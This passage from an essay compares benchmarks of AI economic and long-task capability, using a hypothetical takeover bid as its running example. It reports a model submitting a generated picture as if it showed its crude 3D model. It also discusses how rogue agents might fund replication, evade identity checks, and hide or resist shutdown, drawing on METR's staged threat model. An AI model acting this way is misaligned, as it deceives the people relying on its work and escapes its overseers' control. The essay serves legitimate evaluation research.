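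Better test conditions account for some of the rise. The newest agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, while the others could spend $50, because it costs more to run. But better conditions weren't enough by themselves. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software.

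Models have little room left to improve on GDPval, so comparing them with each other has become more useful than comparing them with people. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version with Elo ratings. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra should win about 44% of their comparisons. Yet Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on a test of multi-week projects with thousands of files. Astra took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have scored lower there because it did less work, not because it was less able.

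### Why the same model can score 85% and 6%

Length can't be the main reason agents do so badly on the freelance projects, even though these take people more than three times as long as GDPval's tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human time, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. On GDPval, by contrast, the models' success fell steadily as tasks got longer.

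The kind of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at. Most of the freelance projects produce something to look at or listen to, partly because the researchers kept only projects that graders could inspect in a web browser. Agents are weaker at making such things and at noticing when they look wrong. They also lack some of the usual tools. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable programs.

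Grading differs too, though it is unclear which benchmark is stricter. The freelance graders know which result is the professional reference, which might make them judge the AI's result more harshly. GDPval's graders don't know, but they count usable work as a loss if the professional's is better. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but subpar.

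The freelance graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than the figure suggests, because two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work improved.

Replacing the graders with AI hasn't worked yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human graders' rate. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share the human graders passed, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. A judge has to open the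 3D model in the right software and look at it to catch this.

The choice of work can change the result just as much. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that sampling occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect AI revenue to come mostly from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. The highest published scores on three tests of economically valuable work are about 12%, 16% and 85%, and none of them measures the share of all valuable work that AI can do.

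A good economic measure should also help predict what businesses do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that company departments tended to increase their use of frontier models faster when GPT-5.6 had brought larger GDPval gains in their kind of work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would still appear about 15% of the time with so few departments.

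### Price and time as measures of difficulty

On SWE-Lancer, a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa had expected price to be a decent substitute for engineers' hours, and wrote in METR's January note that the reason for the result was still unclear.

Prices may depend on much more than the amount of work. A client might pay $1,000 for ten hours of an expert's time or for 50 hours of a beginner's, and might add a bonus for speed. Banks that advise on takeovers often charge a percentage of the purchase price, so Alder might pay its bank ten times as much for advice on buying a company ten times as large, even if the analysis was much the same.

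We can learn little about time horizons from the SWE-Lancer result unless a job's price tracks its hours well. If it does, human time must also be a poor predictor of success on those jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives some support to this possibility, at least for its own projects, where freelancers' reported hours correlate well with their pay and success doesn't fall as the hours rise.

GDPval can't test price separately from task length and occupation, because it calculates each task's value by multiplying hours by the occupation's median wage. But comparing it with the freelance benchmark gives another reason to doubt that expensive work is harder for AI. GDPval work is worth about $45 an hour on average and freelance project work about $22, yet models do much better on GDPval.

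A little evidence points in the other direction. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $287 each on average, less than half the average for the whole set. However, a few very expensive projects raise the average for the whole set, and the median project costs $200, so six projects chosen at random would often average less than the whole set too.

A flat relationship between time and success can also hide a real effect of length. Suppose agents have the following success rates at coding and animation:

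| | Two-hour jobs | 20-hour jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 80% | 40% |
| Animation | 10% | 5% |
| Share of jobs that are coding | 20% | 50% |
| All jobs together | 24% | 22.5% |

Longer jobs are twice as hard in both fields, but the overall success rate hardly changes because more of the long jobs involve coding, which has the higher success rate. So the freelance results don't contradict METR's finding that time predicts success on software tasks, but they suggest that when work varies a lot, the kind of work matters more than its length. The Center for AI Safety's examples include transcribing music, which is quick for a professional but still beyond the models, and digital art, which might take a person hours and a model minutes. Alder's bid requires many kinds of work, so neither the total hours nor the total bill would show which part an agent would fail at.

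Prices also change as AI improves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. If agents can make an acceptable logo for $5, clients will stop paying $200 for one, even though logos are no easier to make. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by keeping the original prices, so its scores are comparable over time but are a poor guide to what an agent could earn today.

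### How much of a takeover looks like paid work?

These benchmarks resemble Alder's bid more than METR's original tasks do. They cover more kinds of work, a single project can need many files that fit together, and people judge the result. A related benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the professions Alder would probably hire. Its tasks take experts about two hours and come with many irrelevant files. The top score was 30% in February. Mercor, the company that makes the benchmark, has since revised it, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%.

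Agents can therefore do much of the paperwork for a takeover. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to find out whether the work succeeded, as with improving a website's search ranking. Alder's managers would have to do all three as they negotiated with shareholders, coordinated banks and lawyers, and waited months to learn whether their arguments had worked.

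In these projects, too, the client wants the agent to succeed, and no rival is trying to sabotage its work. The client's brief also fixes the goal, so an agent making the video for Alder doesn't have to decide whether a video is a sensible way to win over the shareholders or whether Alder should be bidding.

The tasks also mostly lack hidden facts. GDPval's instructions give the full context of each task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

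Some newer tests of professional work leave important facts for the agent to discover. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 tax cases in which records conflict and clients may not know what to ask. In one, a client who has moved out of her flat wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. However, the tax office isn't trying to hide the deadline, whereas Birch's directors would have reason to hide what they know.

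Mistakes in these benchmarks have no lasting consequences. On GDPval, a result that would do serious harm counts the same as one that narrowly loses to a professional's. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so that is about one task in 55. If a plan needed 50 such pieces of work and nobody checked them, the chance of at least one catastrophic result would be about 60%. Newer models may be much safer, but the rate of wins and ties doesn't measure that.

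Checking the work takes time too. GPT-5 finished its GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. But if an expert spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing each result and redoes the ones that aren't good enough, the work gets done only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-5.5's success rate, the same formula gives about 2.3 times as fast. A hostile agent would have to work without this expert review.

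### Money as part of a hostile plan

Earning money also matters because a hostile plan may depend on it. In rogue replication, for example, an agent could use money to rent computers or hire people. An agent's success at paid work without help is direct evidence about one step of such a plan, while its score on a debugging task is only indirect evidence.

Earning money also doesn't require much reliability. An agent that fails at one freelance job can take another, and many copies can work at once. If each successful job brought in $250 after costs, 1,000 copies could make $1 million by completing four jobs each. The automation rate on ordinary projects may therefore be a better guide than a 99% time horizon to whether an AI could carry out the money-earning part of a plan.

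However, the current scores don't show that agents can make a profit. The freelance projects cost about $600 on average, so an agent with Fable 5's success rate would collect about $95 per attempt if its successes had average prices. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150 per attempt, and an agent that always spent that much would lose money. An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it was good at, much as OpenAI's researchers may delegate the tasks they expect agents to finish. In 2025, the successful projects were mostly audio editing, image creation, report writing and data collection.

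But every other user of the same model could offer the same services, which would push prices down towards the cost of running the model. An agent would also have to find clients, gain their trust and get paid, and the Remote Labor Index tests none of this. When agents had to find real customers for their own businesses, all 15 businesses lost money. An agent hiding from its developer would also have to get past identity checks at banks and freelance platforms, and investigators could freeze its accounts.

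An agent might get money more quickly by stealing it than by earning it, but in that case the evidence from cyberattacks is more relevant than any score for freelance work. Either way, its opponents may have money too. Alder can afford to bid for Birch, but Birch's directors can still look for a buyer who will pay more.

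## What other measures have been proposed for what horizons miss?

Alder's managers might consider using an agent with a long METR horizon, a middling Elo rating and a poor score for freelance work. They would have to decide how much weight to give each score. One way to avoid that decision is to merge all the available scores into a single number.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to estimate recent horizons, is the best-known attempt. By mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

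expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once, from benchmark scores alone. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no test. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

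The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The effect of a 20-point gain depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A 20-point gain therefore multiplies the expected odds of success by about 5 on WeirdML and by about 67 on ARC-AGI.

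Unlike METR's suite, the index doesn't run out of hard tasks as long as someone keeps making harder benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. But the index has no link to human time, so Alder's managers can't tell from a score of 150 what size of job to give an agent.

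A single number can also hide a weakness that would ruin a plan. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single ranking of difficulty can't represent. Its index gives each model and each group of people four ability scores instead of one. These might reveal a weakness in negotiation, for example, but only if some of the benchmarks test it.

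### Task lengths without timing people

Other researchers want to keep measuring tasks in human time but avoid paying people to do long ones. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into hours. On those tasks, difficulty and human time are closely related (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues then predicted how long human teams had needed for a set of security contest problems, and 92.3% of their predictions were within a factor of two. They also found that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original figure.

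*BRIDGE* assumes that tasks that are hard for AI also take people a long time. But models are still worse than people at rating critiques of moral arguments, which takes a person a few minutes, so *BRIDGE* would probably estimate that it takes many hours. That estimate could still help rank tasks by their difficulty for AI, but it would no longer reflect how long the task takes people.

A cheaper approach is to ask an AI how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On ordinary coding problems, the models gave nearly the same estimates for long tasks as for medium ones. On security problems, they ranked the tasks correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

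*WeirdML time horizons*, a post by the benchmark's creator, relies entirely on such estimates. Four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 tasks, and their answers sometimes differed more than tenfold. The creator's own estimates for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' answers, were three to eight times lower. The models' estimates give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours. Correcting for the gap between the creator's estimates and the models' reduces this to roughly 5 to 13 hours, which is consistent with METR's estimate of 12. The correction changed the doubling time much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months, so AI judges may become good enough to measure how fast horizons grow before they can measure how long those horizons are.

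Calibration would require people to do at least some of the long tasks, and plans carried out against opponents have no standard human completion time.

### Comparing what a budget buys

METR (2026), a July survey of capability measures, describes several that replace hours with money. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Suppose Alder wants to cut the energy used by one of its factories:

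| Budget | Saving the agent finds | Saving an engineer finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 8% | 3% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 12% | 20% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $10,000. METR's researchers have tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The measure suits work that can always be improved further, where a pass mark would be arbitrary. But if the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error moves the crossing point a long way, and if the agent wins at every budget, they never cross. In a takeover, both curves would also depend on how much Birch spent on its defence.

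The same survey suggests a better scale for reliability. If p is the chance of success, −log₁₀(1 − p) counts the "nines", so 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds as much to the score as going from 90% to 99%, which is about right for a plan with many steps that all have to work. METR would still need hundreds of varied tasks to measure a 99% success rate.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people's actual success rate at each task length. If people complete 16-hour tasks 30% of the time, an agent that does the same has reached human level at that length. This is a fair way to judge whether agents could replace people, but it lowers the required success rate on long tasks, and a long plan needs that rate to be high.

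### Data from real use

OpenAI's records of delegated work are one measure of real use, and METR's *Notes* describe several others. In one, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with a coding agent to put an upper limit on how much more productive the agent made them. In another, it checked public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity for signs of a faster pace.

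Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain can be far below eightfold, presumably because people write less valuable code when code takes less effort to write. Merged code is still a stricter measure than code that passes tests. When METR had maintainers review agents' solutions that passed a public benchmark's tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

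Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In one by METR, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times from AI in early 2026. Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that case in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

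All these data come from work with real context and unclear goals, which is their advantage over METR's suite. But they mostly describe agents working with human help rather than alone against opponents.

### Asking experts to turn scores into probabilities

None of these measures gives the chance that a harmful plan succeeds. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate one part of it. In their scenario, criminals send targeted e-mails to a large company, get into its systems, install malicious software, and steal data or money. The expected damage depends on six quantities:

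1. how many groups would try this
2. how many attempts each makes in a year
3. the chance of getting in
4. the chance of developing and installing working malware
5. the chance of then achieving their aims
6. the damage from each successful attack

The study covered only the fourth. Professional forecasters had already estimated the chance of success at 25% for a group without AI. The experts saw five security contest problems, one at a time. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each problem, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI could solve that problem but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

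The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems in the benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two groups, which again disagreed about transfer. One thought that solving hard contest problems would help criminals a great deal, because many have limited technical skill. The other thought it would help only slightly, because contest problems are isolated puzzles and real malware development is messy. The procedure turns this disagreement into a wide range of probabilities without resolving it.

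Longer problems didn't always seem more dangerous either. One expert lowered the estimate from 45% to 40% when the solving time rose from 42 to 123 minutes, because the longer problem looked more tedious than creative. The experts also asked what level of defence to assume and how long the criminals had. The scenario included neither detail, so each expert may have imagined a different opponent.

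The effect of the fourth step, installing malware, depends on the other steps. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 30% of attempts get in, 25% of those install malware, and 40% of those achieve their aims. Six attacks a year then succeed. If AI raises the success rate at the malware step to 50%, twelve succeed. But if companies respond by halving the rate at the fifth step to 20%, the number falls back to six.

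*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole models of this kind. These often have tens of quantities, and experts must estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. With 30 quantities, each expert would have to give 150 estimates. The method makes assumptions about defenders explicit, which is an improvement on inferring risk directly from a benchmark. The estimates are still opinions, though, and Murray and colleagues recommend testing the steps more directly instead of building more contest problems.

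### Testing a threat one stage at a time

METR did something closer to this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The threat was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what METR thought the agents were able to do:

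| Stage | Could agents do it in early 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| Start a minimal rogue deployment | Plausibly |
| Hide a large one from an active investigation | No |
| Keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down | No |

To assess the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, information about how the companies used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. On one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. But METR found the agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

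I think this is some of the clearest evidence against treating a time horizon as a measure of the ability to carry out a hostile plan. The same generation of agents could do weeks of checkable software work but was still poor at the skills an agent needs when others oppose it. However, the finding is more than half a year old, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

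Splitting a threat into stages shows where a plan would fail. One impossible stage is enough to stop the plan, but only if the plan has to pass through that stage. If investigators would catch Alder's agent buying shares, the agent might find a way to influence the vote without buying any.

Assessors can also set a stage too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the Anthropic case mentioned above, which also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

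### Why keep the time horizon?

METR itself expects the original measure to become less useful as tasks get longer, partly because timing people on long tasks takes so much work. METR spent several researcher-years collecting its first set of human times, which is still incomplete. Having four people attempt one 200-hour task would take 800 hours, and doing this for 30 tasks would take about 12 years of full-time work.

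Results on longer tasks would also be less informative. A METR researcher has pointed out that most tasks longer than about 16 hours aren't self-contained, so benchmark versions leave out more of the real job as tasks get longer. For such tasks, how much AI speeds up a whole project may matter more than the longest task it can do alone. Once agents do better than people at every budget, comparing them with people distinguishes one agent from another only by how much cheaper each is.

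The case for keeping time horizons is that they have useful properties the alternatives lack. METR originally argued that a time horizon covers a very wide range of ability and is meaningful on its own, whereas most scores only rank models. To the extent that an agent's horizon is stable across tasks, it can also be used to predict performance on untested tasks. Alder's managers could reasonably use it to judge whether an agent can build the financial model for the bid, and use other evidence for questions about Birch's directors.

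### What each measure captures

In the table below, "high reliability" means the measure can establish success rates of about 99%. "Plan structure" means the measure separates steps, branches or irreversible actions from total length. "Missing information" means agents have to discover facts or goals, and "live opposition" means someone responds to their moves during the attempt. In the last four rows, crosses mark pairs that no published measure seems to test together.

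| Measure | High reliability | Plan structure | Missing information | Live opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | No | Only through human time | Rarely | No |
| Messiness score | No | Partly | Yes | One point of 16 |
| Depth, branching and similar counts | No | Yes | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 and clarification tests | No | No | Yes | No |
| Forecasting scores | No | No | Yes | No |
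| Elo ratings from games | No | No | In some games | Yes |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No | No | Yes | Yes, but mild |
| AISI's cyber ranges | No | Partly | Yes | Not yet |
| Pay-based benchmarks | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | No | Not separately | No |
| *BRIDGE* and AI difficulty judges | No | No | Not separately | No |
| Expenditure horizon | No | No | Not separately | No |
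| Data from real use | No | No | Not separately | Rarely |
| Expert translation into risk | By judgment | Yes | By judgment | By judgment |
| Staged threat-model tests | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly by judgment |
| No published measure | ✗ | ✗ | | |
| No published measure | ✗ | | ✗ | |
| No published measure | ✗ | | | ✗ |
| No published measure | | ✗ | | ✗ |
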